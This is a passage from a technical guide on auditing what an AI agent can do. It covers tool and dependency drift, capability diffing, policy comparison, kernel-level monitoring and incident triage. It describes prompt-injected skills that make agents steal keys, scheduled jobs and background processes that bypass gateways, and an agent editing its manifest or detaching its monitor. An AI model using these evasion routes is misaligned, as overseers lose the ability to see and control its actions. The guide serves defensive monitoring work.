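False alarms would be frequent if an agent used many tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive versions of MCP servers and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The average numbers of tools and parameters also tended to rise with each version. Someone has to review these changes, even though most are presumably ordinary development.

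These percentages cover whole version histories, so they don't show how many tools change in a week or a month. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days, but not the definitions that live servers send to agents. According to the paper, nobody had measured how often live tools need rescanning, and checking mainly the entries that have changed before misses others that need a new review. Without a measured rate, there is no good basis for choosing a weekly or monthly check. Computing a hash takes almost no time, so it is easiest to check every list the agent receives.

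### Changes behind an unchanged definition

A hash of a tool's definition does not cover the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. Suppose the accounting service's tool for checking an invoice starts sending a copy of each request to an advertising company. The tool's name, description and parameters can stay the same, and so can the hash. *MCP-38* lists several ways this can happen, including a server that redirects requests to another address, a backdoor in the server's code and a malicious update to one of its libraries.

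Signatures don't help with this either. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the security engineer Nik Kale describes a tool whose server starts leaking data weeks after publication. The signature on the published package is still valid because the package hasn't changed.

Testing the tool's behaviour is one partial remedy. *ProbeID* (2026) sends a tool the same calls at different times and scores how far the answers have moved from the original ones, up to a maximum of 1. Over 77 days it found seven tools whose behaviour drifted. One tool's score rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days, even though its pinned version number did not change.

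A change in a tool's answers does not necessarily mean the system has new access. A tool that reported current conditions scored 1.00 at every check, as expected, because its correct answer keeps changing. A tool that listed accessible folders also jumped to 1.00, but only because something changed on the researchers' machine.

The researchers also simulated a rug pull across 16 benchmark tasks. Checking tools before use reduced corrupted calls from 93 to 20, or from 6.3% to 1.7%. The remaining 20 matter to anyone recording what a system cannot do, because even one call can leak a password. Replaying calls also can't reveal a side effect that leaves the answer unchanged, such as the copy sent to the advertising company.

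### Dependency drift

Most software relies on packages written by other people, called dependencies. If a skill tells the agent to install a package for reading spreadsheets but doesn't specify a version, the installer fetches whatever version is current. Because of this *dependency drift*, a skill that an operator reviewed in March may run different code in June even though its own files haven't changed.

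Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of the skills in their marketplace study declared at least one dependency. Of these, 2,830 (99%) left at least one *unpinned*, meaning they didn't fix its version. A hash of such a skill's folder is therefore weak evidence that the skill will do the same thing next month. In 75 skills, a dependency also pointed to a host that an outsider might be able to take over and use to supply the code. The study did not measure how many dependencies later changed.

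An operator can fix this by recording the exact version and hash of every package, including the packages that those packages install, and refusing to install anything else. Pinning versions this way also delays security fixes, so the operator will have to update the packages eventually, but can choose when to do so and compare the old and new code first.

### Comparing what two versions of a package can do

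Reading all the code in an update is rarely practical, and most of it has nothing to do with access. Capslock, Google's tool for analyzing packages written in the Go programming language, identifies the code related to access. Go programs open files and network connections mainly through the standard library, so Capslock looks for routes from a package's functions to the library's privileged ones. It does this by following what Google's *capslock* (2025) calls "transitive calls", which pass through any number of other functions.

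Suppose the invoice assistant uses a Go library to read PDF files, and version 1.5 is about to replace version 1.4. The operators would compare them as follows:

1. They run Capslock on version 1.4 and save the results to a file.
2. For each function, Capslock works out which other functions it might call, and which functions those might call in turn.
3. Where a chain reaches a privileged function, Capslock assigns a capability to every function in the chain. For example, a chain ending in a function that reads a file gets `FILES`, and one that opens a connection gets `NETWORK`.
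4. They run Capslock on version 1.5 with the `compare` option, which the Capslock manual describes, and the saved file. The result shows which capabilities have changed.
5. They look up an example chain for each new capability and read that part of the code.

This comparison raises few enough alarms that people can investigate them. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of Go package updates require a new capability.

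The vocabulary of capabilities affects this rate. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023), a study of packages for the JavaScript system Node.js, counted each newly used module or built-in object as a new capability. Major releases needed new capabilities far more often than patch releases, which usually only fix bugs. But even among patch releases, 14.7% or 20.4% needed them, depending on how finely the tool traced the code, and the study concluded that this rate would probably cause too many false alarms. Capslock's short list of broad capabilities produces fewer alarms but misses some changes.

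#### False alarms and missed changes

According to Google's *Caveats*, Capslock assumes that any block of code in a function might run. If a function reads a file only when a certain setting is on, Capslock reports `FILES` for every package that calls the function, including packages that always leave the setting off. Capslock may also follow a call to a type of object that never occurs at that point when the program runs.

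Capslock can't analyze some code, such as C code or other programs that the package starts. It reports these as separate capabilities, which is the safe choice, but the operator then has to find out what the code does. The results also depend on the operating system, so a baseline made on a Mac won't match one made on Linux.

In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) measured what Capslock misses. They added code that steals data to packages in five large Go programs, one package at a time, and checked whether Capslock detected a new capability in each. Across the five programs, it did so for 176 of the 653 packages that ran during the tests, or 27%. Of the packages it missed, 365 were ones it had been unable to place in its map of calls. The other 112 misses came largely from its broad categories. For example, Capslock counts reading and writing files as one capability, so it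 reports nothing new when a package that only read files starts writing them.

Cesarano and colleagues compared Capslock with their own tool, which watches programs as they run and caught nearly all of these cases. But the programs also contained 1,056 packages that never ran in the tests, so a tool of that kind could not observe them. Capslock detected the added code in 725 of these packages (69%). Comparing packages before an update is therefore worthwhile, but if the comparison finds no new access, that is weak evidence that the update adds none.

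#### Automatic checks in the build

git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) builds on Capslock to make the comparison automatic. Developers save a baseline alongside their code, and the automated build fails if a package gains a capability. The error message shows the chain of calls responsible. If the developers expected the change, they run `capcheck update`, which overwrites the baseline. They can also run it just to get the build working again, which accepts every new capability at once. The owner of the record should therefore have to approve changes to the baseline file.

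The documentation advises most projects to ignore `FILES` and `NETWORK` because they produce too many alarms, and to watch for riskier capabilities such as starting other programs. That may suit a general software project, but operators who followed this advice for the PDF library would get no alarm when the library gained network access.

Even with `NETWORK` switched on, the operators could miss the change if they check the assistant as a single package. The assistant already has `NETWORK` because it connects to the accounting service, so the new version of the library adds nothing to its list. The operators have to compare the two versions of the library itself.

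### Comparing permissions instead of text

Access policies can also change between versions, and it is tempting to compare them line by line. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, shows why this can fail. The paper describes Zelkova, the software behind Amazon's policy checks, and uses two policies for a university course folder:

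| | Allowed | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy X** | Students may read the exam; teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers | Nothing explicitly |
| **Policy Y** | Everyone may read everything in the folder | Students may not read the answers |

If an administrator replaced X with Y, anyone on the internet who isn't a student could then read the answers, and even students could read any other file in the folder, such as the class list. A hurried reviewer might still conclude that Y is stricter, because a line-by-line comparison would show a new rule that keeps students away from the answers.

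A line-by-line comparison can also raise a false alarm. If somebody merges two rules into one with the same effect, the text changes but nobody gains access. Simple pattern checks, such as a search for wildcards, don't solve the problem because a deny rule elsewhere may cancel the wildcard. Trying every possible request is impractical because there are far too many users, files and conditions.

Zelkova instead turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly those requests that the policy allows. If *q* stands for a request, the new policy grants new access when at least one *q* satisfies

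*P*<sub>new</sub>(*q*) and not *P*<sub>old</sub>(*q*).

A new policy grants new access if it allows a request that the old one refuses. An SMT solver, a type of program, either finds such a request or proves that none exists. If X is the old policy and Y is the new one, a stranger's request to read the class list is an example. If Y is the old policy and X is the new one, there is no such request, because Y allows everything that X allows. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

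AWS offers customers this comparison as its check for new access. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that the check fails in the rare cases when the software cannot determine whether a statement grants new access. This can cause a false alarm, but it makes a pass more trustworthy. A failed check reports only one offending statement at a time, so the customer has to fix it and repeat the check until it passes.

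The comparison can also use a fixed upper limit instead of the old policy. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes an automated check that compares every proposed edit with a reference policy and posts any failure as a comment for the reviewers. Unlike a comparison with the previous version, this catches a series of small, separately approved additions that together exceed the limit.

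Like AWS's check for forbidden access, this one covers only the policies that the customer supplies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a storage folder in one company account and a user role called Ace in another. Changing the folder's policy to trust Ace's whole account gives Ace access only if a policy in that account also lets Ace read the folder. The effect of the change on Ace therefore depends on a policy that nobody edited. Amazon has since built software that analyzes such policies together and uses it in several of its own applications. An operator who has only the single-policy check should also test the agent's access directly.

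### One update of the invoice assistant

Suppose three things change in the same week:

- The PDF library's new version adds code that downloads missing fonts from the internet.
- The accounting service's `check_invoice` tool gains an optional `recipient` field. If the agent fills it in, the service emails the result to that address.
- An administrator at the company gives the assistant's access token the right to send documents, because another program uses the same token and needs that right. The range of actions that a token permits is called its *scope*.

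The operators have hashes of the tool definitions and a Capslock baseline for the library. They also have a saved list of the token's rights, which they compare with a new list from the accounting service. For illustration, the table includes AWS's check and a fourth change, in which the accounting service quietly starts emailing every result to a marketing firm.

| Change | Tool hash | Capslock on the library | AWS's check | List of token rights |
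|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library adds network code | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Tool gains `recipient` | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Token's scope widens | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Service emails results behind an unchanged definition | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

AWS's check catches none of the four changes because the accounting service keeps its own permissions and no Amazon policy has changed. The check would have caught the third change if the token had belonged to an Amazon account and the administrator had widened that account's policy. Comparing only tool names would also have missed all four, since `check_invoice` has kept its name.

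The library changes when the operators install the update, so they can run Capslock before installing it. The administrator can widen the token on any day without telling them, so they need to compare the token's rights on a schedule, ideally before each day's invoices.

Next, the operators classify what they found. The firewall still blocks every host except the accounting service, so the font downloads will fail and "cannot contact other hosts" remains true. The operators could approve the library as it is, but removing the download code would be better because a later firewall change could allow the downloads.

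The other two changes have to be considered together. The manifest lists two reasons for the entry "cannot send mail": the assistant has no mail tool, and its account has no right to send. Neither change is enough alone, because the service would refuse to send the email without the new right, and the assistant would have no tool that used the right without the new field. With both, the assistant can email invoice details to any address, including one that a supplier has hidden in an invoice. Separate reviewers of the tool and the token could each reasonably approve the change, and the entry would still become false.

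The operators should therefore apply all the proposed changes to a test copy and repeat the tests for every absence, using the new field in the mail test. The simplest repair is to give the other program its own token and restore the assistant's old scope. The operators can also have the agent software reject any call that includes `recipient`.

None of this would reveal that the accounting service is emailing the marketing firm. The service sends the emails from its own machines, so they don't pass through the assistant's firewall, and the assistant's requests look the same as before. The operators could notice only if they saw an effect of the emails, for example if a supplier they had invented for testing started to receive advertising.

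## Comparing declared and observed actions while the system runs

The invoice assistant can gain new access without being updated. For example, an administrator can open the firewall for another program, or the accounting service can start emailing a marketing firm from its own machines. To notice such changes, the operators have to record what the assistant does during normal work and compare it with the manifest. Where they record these actions determines which changes they can find.

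### Five places to observe an agent

An agent's transcript, the log of its messages and tool calls, can leave out most of what happened. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this by adding an instruction to a citation-checking skill, telling the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The transcript contains one command, which finished without an error. But the *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the kernel, show that the script opened the user's private key and then connected to a host outside the task's allowed list.

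Operators can record an agent's actions in at least five places:

| Place | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The user's request and each tool call | What a script or server does once the call starts |
| Tool gateway | Calls that pass through it, with their arguments | Direct connections, and local tool servers that bypass it |
| System calls | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The user's request, the content of encrypted traffic, and actions on other machines |
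| Network traffic | The destination, time and size of each connection | File access, encrypted content, and often the program responsible |
| Receiving service's log | What an account did at that service | Everything elsewhere, and which program used a shared account |

A *gateway* is a program between the agent and its tool servers that checks each call before passing it on. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines how much of an agent's activity such controls cover. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. A gateway in front of tool servers on the network reliably covers one of these routes, or three if local tool servers' traffic also goes through it. Five routes, including background processes that outlive a tool call and jobs the agent leaves with the system's scheduler, bypass every control outside the kernel.

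By the same analysis, a monitor in the kernel could cover 13 of the 15 routes, but a real product may cover fewer. One kernel-level control checked seven of the researchers' 15 test actions. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it did not watch. These tests used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the coverage figures are based on the analysis of designs.

Kernel records and application records also reveal different attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions both ways and tested ten attack detectors on the records. They scored each detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random attack session above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For tools that secretly copied credentials into a log, the average score was 0.98 with kernel records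 and 0.59 with application records. For false references planted in retrieved documents, it was 0.70 with kernel records and 0.91 with application records, because that attack changes text and leaves no distinctive trace in the system calls. A manifest lists actions such as reading files and contacting hosts, so kernel and network records are better than the transcript for checking it.

The accounting service's own log may be the most useful record of mail, because the service sends the messages. But the provider also controls the log and could leave out the emails to the marketing firm.

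### Keeping both records out of the agent's reach

The comparison uses the manifest and the log, so an agent that can change either one can make a mismatch disappear. An agent might do this without bad intent if, for example, an employee asks it to fix a failing check and it simply adds the missing entry to the manifest.

In *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a privileged process loads the rules into the kernel before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions on itself but cannot remove the ones it started with. Operators can similarly protect a manifest by storing it under an account the agent cannot use and loading it before each session.

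The log should leave the agent's machine as soon as possible. Microsoft's governance toolkit, which checks tool calls at a gateway, links each log entry to the previous one by hash, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. A monitor inside the agent's container is easier to attack. King and colleagues used one and acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle detach it. The attempt would appear in the log, but their detectors did not look for it.

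A gateway log needs checking even if no one has altered it, because a "denied" entry records only the gateway's decision. Toyoda and colleagues accept a "denied" entry only when the kernel log confirms that the action never took place.

### The comparison in five steps

1. **Collect.** Gather events from every observation point, with the time and whether each action succeeded.
2. **Map.** Translate each event into the manifest's vocabulary *V*. Opening a file to change it becomes "write files", for example. If no entry fits, treat the action as undeclared.
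3. **Attribute.** Find out which session and which tool caused the event.
4. **Subtract.** Discard every successful action that the declared set *D* allows, including its limits on folders and hosts. The remainder is *O* \ *D*, the observed actions that nobody declared.
5. **Report.** Group what remains by action, tool and resource, and report each group once, with the first event as evidence. List blocked attempts separately.

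Mapping can be mostly mechanical. The software described in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) sorts a tool's kernel events into commands, file access and network connections. Identifying host names takes more work because the system call that opens a connection contains only a numeric address. *AgentSpy* looks up the name in a log of network traffic.

Events are easiest to attribute to a session when each session has its own container and monitor. King and colleagues tested this on 30 sessions, run three at a time, and none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log.

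Linking an action to the request that caused it is harder when the action happens much later. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links system events to a model's response partly by following the processes the agent starts and partly by looking at events in the next 100 to 500 milliseconds. Both methods fail if the agent installs a scheduled job that runs an hour later, because the system's scheduler starts the job and the time window has passed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a label to each file the agent writes and passes the label on to any program that opens the file. In a test, this traced a scheduled job's network connection to the exchange with the model that had set up the job. The researchers have not measured how often labels get lost or spread to unrelated programs.

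### Six log lines from the invoice assistant

Suppose an administrator has opened the firewall for another program on the same network. The assistant's PDF library still contains the code that downloads missing fonts, and the assistant still shares its access token with a reporting program. The logs for one invoice read:

```
1  09:00:01  gateway  session 41       read_invoice 0117.pdf     ok
2  09:00:01  kernel   session 41       open 0117.pdf to read     ok
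3  09:00:02  network  assistant        connect fonts.example     ok
4  09:00:03  kernel   session 41       create 0117.tmp           refused
5  09:00:04  gateway  session 41       check_invoice 0117        ok
6  09:00:05  service  assistant token  email document 0098       ok
```

| Line | Action in *V* | Attributed to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read files | `read_invoice` | Declared |
| 2 | Read files | `read_invoice` | Declared; same action as line 1 |
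| 3 | Contact other hosts | PDF library, during `read_invoice` | **Undeclared** |
| 4 | Write files | PDF library, during `read_invoice` | Blocked attempt |
| 5 | Contact the listed host | `check_invoice` | Declared |
| 6 | Send mail | Reporting program | Another program's action |

The gateway has no record of the connection in line 3. The agent made an ordinary call to read an invoice, and the library opened the connection while processing the file. An operator with only the gateway log would have found nothing wrong, but the connection appears in the network log, so the claim "cannot contact other hosts" is false.

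Line 6 would cause a false alarm if the operators matched it by token alone. The service also logs the address each request came from, and this one came from the reporting program's machine, so the assistant did not send the email. But the line shows that the token can send mail, which means the manifest entry "account has no right to send" is out of date.

### Storing mismatches as logical facts

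The same comparison can screen a tool before an agent uses it. *ToolGuardian*, the system that stores each mismatch between a tool's description and its effects as a fact, gathers its evidence at four levels:

- **Description.** The system extracts what the publisher says the tool does and treats it as an untrusted claim.
- **System calls.** A trace shows file access, network use and new processes, but it may not distinguish a normal request from theft.
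- **Mock execution.** The tool runs with typical inputs and imitation outside services, which reveals what data it reads and where it sends it. Code that those inputs don't trigger stays hidden.
- **Source analysis.** Software searches the code for behaviour that no run has triggered. It may flag code that never runs.

If a tool that mentions no network use sends a request during mock execution, the system records:

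```
effect_mismatch(tool, undeclared_network_access).
```

Rules written in *Answer Set Programming*, a language for logical conditions, then determine what to do. For example, one rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. A solver applies the rules to the facts, so the same facts always produce the same decision, and a reviewer can see which rule caused it.

The researchers tested 16 tools, of which eight were harmless and eight contained malicious code but kept their original descriptions. F1 combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of malicious tools rejected.

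| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Plus system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% | 0.77 |
| Plus mock execution | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% | 0.86 |
| Plus source analysis | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% | 0.82 |

Source analysis exposed one more malicious tool, but it also led the system to reject two harmless ones. One of the harmless tools controls a terminal, and its code can start programs, run other code and capture the screen. An administrator could have good reasons to want these abilities, but the rules treated the combination as too dangerous. The extra evidence is still useful for a record of what an AI system cannot do, because a tool that can capture the screen makes the entry "cannot capture the screen" false, whether or not the tool's author is honest.

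The researchers also tested 20 situations in which an agent was already at work, 12 involving a single call and eight involving several steps. In one workflow, a database tool retrieves records and a GitHub tool then posts them to an outside project. Each call is acceptable alone, but the sequence discloses the data. The logical rules classified all 20 situations correctly, as did a hand-written program and a language model with full instructions. Without its rules about combinations, the hand-written program missed four of the eight multi-step cases.

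The test is too small to support more than weak conclusions. The difference between 88% and 81% accuracy is a single tool, and 14 correct decisions out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 98%. By the formula used for ability tests, rejecting none of eight harmless tools rules out only false-rejection rates above 31%. Three of the malicious tools are also variants of the same GitHub client, so they provide less independent evidence than three unrelated tools would. The perfect score on the 20 situations is even weaker evidence, because the researchers designed those situations together with the rules.

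### Baselines learned from behaviour

An operator can run an agent for a while and use whatever it does as the baseline for normal behavior, instead of writing down what it may do. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a framework that builds such a baseline from the tools an agent actually calls. AgentTrust uses the agent card, which lists the agent's declared skills, only to generate test requests and to check the result.

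AgentTrust might send a weather agent a request for the weather in Paris, which is within the declared skill. It might also send a request to schedule a meeting, which is clearly outside the skill, or a question about how much snow Boston got last winter, which sounds similar to the Paris request but requires historical data. The tools the agent uses for requests within its skill form the baseline. A language model then judges whether each of those tools fits a skill on the card.

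Another model scores each of the agent's answers from 0 to 1, and the tool records can lower that score. Using a declared tool for a request outside the agent's skills halves the score. Answering a weather question from memory, without calling any tool, reduces it to zero. One call to an undeclared tool sets the agent's entire trust score to zero. This rule catches an agent that secretly uses an undeclared tool and then refuses the request, which a check of the answer alone would miss. Red Hat gives no detection rates.

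A learned baseline can reveal that behaviour has changed, but not whether the original behaviour was allowed. The main danger is that the baseline may already include the access the operator wants to find. If the assistant's PDF library was already downloading fonts when the operators began recording, the baseline would include the font host, and later downloads would look normal. Similarly, in the test environments that were online from the start, a baseline from the earliest runs could have included internet access.

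Operators should therefore compare the baseline with the manifest before using it. AgentTrust makes a similar check against the agent's card, but the card may be inaccurate and the model may judge a tool too leniently.

Rare actions can cause false alarms. If an assistant produces a tax report only in January, a baseline recorded in June will make the report look suspicious. Red Hat acknowledges that the method is harder to apply to agents with dozens of tools, some of which they seldom use.

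A baseline also goes out of date as the agent changes, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scores a changed agent against both its old baseline and one recalibrated on trusted runs of the new version. Recalibration reduces false alarms only by treating recent behaviour as normal, so somebody has to check that behaviour for new access first.

### What system-level monitors cost and catch

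Several recent monitors use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. These monitors slow agents down only modestly, but their detection results are hard to compare because each team tested something different.

| Monitor | Added running time | Detection result |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSight* | 2.9% on average over three coding tasks | Caught a planted instruction in one case study |
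| *ActPlane* | 1.9% on agent tasks, up to 8.4% when compiling a kernel | Prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour in a 361-task benchmark |
| *AgentLoupe* | 4.5% to 8.0% over three tasks | Traced two delayed attacks to their source |
| *AgentSpy* | No significant difference | Caught 14 of 18 attacks, with no false alarms |

The test of *AgentSpy* comes closest to checking a manifest. Its rules forbid reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unlisted hosts. One system call is enough to prove a violation. All four missed attacks added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, the version-control program. The change stayed inside the workspace, and the agent never contacted the address, so no rule applied.

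In the other 32 runs, the agent did nothing malicious and the monitor raised no alarm. This rules out only false-alarm rates above about 9% per run. The speed comparison used ten runs with monitoring and ten without for each task, enough to detect only large slowdowns.

The choice of rules seems to matter more than the monitoring software. *AgentSpy* detected these attacks using custom rules for Falco, an open-source monitor. King and colleagues applied Falco's default rules to their sessions and got an AUROC of about 0.57, barely better than guessing. The two teams used different attacks, but the default rules are a plausible reason for the poor result. They describe suspicious activity on a server, where a new shell may be a warning sign, whereas a coding agent routinely opens shells as part of its work.

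For tool servers that operators run themselves, a smaller check may be enough. The guest post in VentureBeat proposes a proxy that compares each server's outgoing connections with its declared addresses. If a currency converter contacts anything other than its declared exchange-rate service, the proxy shuts the converter down. The post estimates that the proxy adds less than 10 milliseconds per call.

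### How many alarms are real

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because undeclared actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 calls a day, of which 20 are undeclared. The monitor detects 95% of undeclared calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- Real alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alerts: 199,980 × 0.001 ≈ 200

Only 19 of the 219 alerts, or about 9%, are real. In general, if π is the share of calls that are undeclared, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

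π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Perfect detection would add just one real alert a day. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 90% |

Security staff have long faced this problem, known as the *base-rate fallacy*. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were true attacks.

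Published tests of agent monitors tend to hide the problem of false alarms because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but they calculated that if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts, or about one in 13, would be real.

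### Exact comparison and anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how unusual an action looks, and the operator investigates actions that score above a chosen threshold. Normal work always includes some unusual actions, so false alarms continue. Exact comparison has no threshold, and its false alarms usually have a specific cause, such as a missing manifest entry. If all 200 false alerts in the example came from one undeclared but legitimate host, step 5 would group them into one report, and the operator could stop them by correcting one line of the manifest.

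Exact comparison also handles new tools better than trained detectors do, because a tool that nobody declared is outside *D* the first time the agent calls it. Abbasi and colleagues found that when fewer than about half the calls used tools from the training data, the detectors that had previously done best did worse than weaker ones. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this, but no detector trained on one of their two benchmarks did better than chance on the other.

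*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compared checking tool calls against a declared list with detecting unusual behaviour. Before each task, a language model read the user's request and the tool catalogue and listed the tools and arguments the task should need. Ordinary code then checked every call against that list, which took about six microseconds. When 5% of normal calls raised false alarms, this check caught 76% of the calls that came from planted instructions. Detectors of unusual behaviour caught between 7% and 12%.

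These results come from replaying the logs of an older model, GPT-4o. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of 20 planted instructions. A 5% false alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in 200,000 calls. False alarms occur partly because the model has to guess what each task will need. The tool lists alone would have blocked 16% of harmless tasks, mostly because they left out a necessary tool. A manifest for the whole system avoids this guesswork and should raise far fewer alarms, but it also permits actions that a particular task doesn't need.

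Anomaly scores did better than the per-task list when another person took over a user's account. The list was no better than guessing, because the intruder's requests determined what the list allowed. The best behavioural detector caught 24% of the intruder's calls at the same 5% false-alarm rate. A manifest would also miss the intruder, as long as the calls stayed inside *D*.

Exact comparison can also err at each of its steps. Two companies that use the same hosting provider may share a numeric address, so the mapping may return the wrong name. A shared token can lead to wrong attribution, as in line 6. Comparison can miss a harmful sequence of actions that are each permitted. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit had this gap because it checked each call separately.

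### Why a quiet log cannot confirm an absence

One connection to another host disproves "cannot contact other hosts", but a lack of connections doesn't confirm it, however long it lasts. Suppose the firewall is open but every supplier uses standard fonts. The PDF library then has nothing to download, so the network log may show no connections for a year, even though the system could contact other hosts the whole time. The log would first show a connection when an invoice with an unusual font arrives.

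The operators also cannot count the quiet days as failed attempts in the sample-size formula, because nobody tried to reach another host on those days.

Silence can also mean that the monitoring has failed, or that nobody has looked. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months even though the company had the transcripts. To rule out a broken monitor, Toyoda and colleagues begin each run with an action that the rules must block, and they proceed only once the denial appears in the log. The invoice assistant's operators could do this every morning and record the result beside the claim:

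```yaml
run_commands:
  observed: "no program started by the assistant since 2026-12-01"
  source: "kernel log, stored on another machine, no gaps"
  control: "2026-12-04: blocked test command appeared in the log"
  limits: "ordinary invoices only; nobody searched for other routes"
```

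## Deciding what a mismatch means and who must act

The invoice assistant's network log shows a connection to a font server, although its manifest records that it cannot contact other hosts. Somebody has to decide first whether to stop the assistant, because the connection may stay open while people investigate. They then have to find out why it could connect before choosing whether to change the system or the manifest. If they correct the manifest first, the next connection will look normal.

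### Finding the cause

The operators should begin by saving the logs, the configuration and a copy of the running container, because a restart can erase temporary files and background processes. They can then narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. **Check the event.** A second log should confirm the destination, the program responsible and whether the action succeeded.
2. **Repeat the action on the saved baseline.** The test copy needs the old firewall rules and account rights as well as the old software. If the action succeeds there, the record was probably wrong from the start. If it fails there but works on the live system, something has changed.
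3. **Look for an approval.** It has to name this agent and this access. An approval to open the firewall for another program doesn't count.
4. **Call the tool without the model.** If the same input produces the same action, the tool or one of its libraries is responsible.
5. **Read the transcript.** If the action happens only when the agent picks certain arguments or combines certain tools, the transcript may show what it was trying to do and whether a document contained planted instructions.

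| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping error | The address or the program in the report was wrong | Correct the mapping and leave the manifest alone |
| Wrong or out-of-date record | The access exists, but nobody approved it for this agent | Remove the access, keep the entry, and repeat every test that relied on the same control |
| Approved but unrecorded grant | A dated approval names the agent and the access | Test the remaining absences, then record the grant and its limits |
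| Faulty or hostile tool | A direct call reproduces the action | Disable the tool and revoke any credential it could have read |
| Route that nobody knew of | The action depends on the agent's choices | End the session, close the route and search for similar ones |

These causes often combine. The connection fails in the assistant's baseline, so the access is new. The firewall's change history shows that an administrator opened it for another program, and a direct call to `read_invoice` with the same PDF downloads the font again. The record is therefore out of date, and the library does something the operators never wanted. They have to remove the download code and also narrow the firewall rule, because fixing only the library would leave the connection open to everything else in the container.

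It can take weeks to tell a faulty tool from a hostile one, and the operators shouldn't wait for the answer. A library that requests a font by name looks careless, while one that also sends the contents of the invoice looks hostile, though a badly written error reporter might do the same. In both cases the data has left, so the operators have to disable the tool and replace any exposed passwords.

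The cause also affects how an organisation classifies the event. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence agent" for a model with software and tools that let it act autonomously. It defines a *control incident* as significant actions by such an agent that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. Actions that result from an attacker's planted text count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without causing one. The font download came from a library during an ordinary call, so it probably isn't a control incident, but the open firewall could well be a near-miss.

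Many organisations lack the logs for this kind of investigation. Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments, sponsored a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that 26% had found an AI agent or tool connected to systems without security approval. Illumio benefits from such results, and respondents were judging their own organisations. Still, the drop from 84% to 49% is hard to attribute to the sponsor's influence, since the same people answered both questions. The drop suggests that many of them have an overview of their agents but could not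 complete step 1 for a particular action.

### When to stop the agent automatically

Stopping an agent delays its work. Let *B* be the cost of that delay, *H* the further loss that a stop would prevent if the alarm is genuine, and *q* the probability that it is genuine. On average, stopping is worthwhile when

*q* > *B*/*H*.

Suppose pausing the assistant for an afternoon costs the company $500 and a leak of suppliers' bank details would cost $50,000. The operators should stop the assistant even if an alarm has only a 1% chance of being genuine. If the worst outcome were $1,000 of damaged files, they should stop it only when the chance exceeds 50%. Real operators may not know *H* to within a factor of ten. For reading credentials or contacting unknown hosts, however, *H* is usually so much larger than *B* that this uncertainty hardly affects the decision.

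*H* includes only losses that haven't happened yet, so it shrinks as losses occur while people deliberate. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. An agent can copy a whole folder of invoices in far less time. Where a control can block an action before it completes, that is better than responding afterward.

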